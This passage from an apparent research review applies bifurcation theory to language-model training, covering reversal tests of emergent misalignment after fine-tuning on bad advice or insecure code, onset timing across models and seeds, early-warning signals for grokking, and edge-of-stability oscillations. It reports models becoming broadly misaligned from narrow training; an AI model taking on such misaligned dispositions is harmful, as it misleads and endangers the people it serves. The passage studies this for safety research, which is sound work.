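Rao and colleagues also came closest to a reversal test. They trained the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples removed the misalignment and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back, which looked like hysteresis. But most of this effect was an artefact of answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the third phase.

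*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds that misalignment drops steeply once a model trains on harmless data, however long it first trained on bad data, which gives no sign of a deep trap. But neither experiment properly tests for a fold, because switching from all bad data to all good data may push a model out of a trap that it would not escape after a smaller change. A proper test would raise the share of bad examples in small steps, let the model settle after each step, and then lower the share in the same way.

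#### Differences between models and seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both seeds tested. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply, although the model had already learned 93% of the coding task by then. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

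Across all affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable, so stopping early often avoids it with little loss of task learning. The evidence about the type of transition is weak, since two seeds give little information about the spread of onset times. The onset was also defined by statistical significance, so a difference that grows gradually from the first step would seem to begin late. When the models trained on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared much earlier, at about 39% of task progress, and all 12 models in that test developed it. The delay therefore depends heavily on how close the training material is to the behaviour being scored.

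### Whether anyone has measured slowing down

None of the experiments on attention, induction heads or emergent misalignment measured how quickly a network recovers from a small disturbance or fitted the exponent with which the recovery rate falls. In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) still listed as an open problem whether variance and autocorrelation rise before grokking, the formation of induction heads or sudden spikes in the loss.

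The nearest candidate for a warning signal is a quantity similar to heat capacity, which Hennick and Corlouer (2026) calculate from a network's spectrum. In physics, heat capacity reflects the size of energy fluctuations, which grow without limit at many second-order transitions. Lavie and colleagues know of no other work that uses such fluctuations as a warning in training. Howe notes that Hennick and Corlouer studied four kinds of transition but reported neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. If the signal proves reliable, it should be strongest before continuous transitions, such as the onset of uniform attention in linear networks, and weaker before a first-order jump in softmax attention with long sequences.

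Some signs of grokking are described as critical slowing down but do not meet its definition. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) fits the time remaining before generalisation as the distance between an entropy measure and its threshold, raised to the power 1.65, and calls this consistent with critical slowing down. But an exponent above 1 means that the entropy speeds up as it approaches the threshold. The fit also explains only about half of the variation. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a rise in curvature 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, which is also a different signal from slow recovery.

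### Oscillations in training

The regular oscillations seen in training come from a flip bifurcation, like the alternating heartbeats of the chick cells. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small deviation from a minimum by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ exceeds 2, this factor falls below −1, so the deviation changes sign and grows at every step.

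A Hopf bifurcation, or its stepwise counterpart, would need a complex pair of factors to reach size 1. Plain gradient descent cannot produce one at a minimum, because the curvatures of a loss are always real numbers. Momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, does allow complex pairs. They solve

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0,

so each member of a complex pair has size √β. This is less than 1, and the oscillations fade. Stability again ends only when a real factor passes −1.

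Farid observed the alternation in a one-block transformer trained on all its data at every step to eliminate sampling noise. With its slow trend removed, the loss had a lag-1 autocorrelation between −0.97 and −0.99 at the ten lowest learning rates. At higher rates the oscillation became less regular, and at the highest rates training diverged. In the runs that trained successfully, the largest curvature ended at 1.00 to 1.21 times the threshold 2/η.

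Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and bifurcation theory explains part of it. *Trajectory Alignment* (2023) derives a flip bifurcation in a simplified one-variable version of gradient descent. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, explains how training can still converge there. Convergence depends on the sign of a nonlinear coefficient, much as the sign of the cubic term separates gentle from abrupt pitchforks. Practical networks seem to have the sign that allows convergence, but no theory yet explains why.

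The flip is therefore the closest match in training to a Hopf bifurcation. The loss alternates from step to step while its average keeps falling. The jumps in capability and disposition are different, and neither the learning of attention patterns nor the onset of emergent misalignment has been shown to begin with a growing oscillation. Rao and colleagues saw irregular waves in their adapter, but these continued whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.
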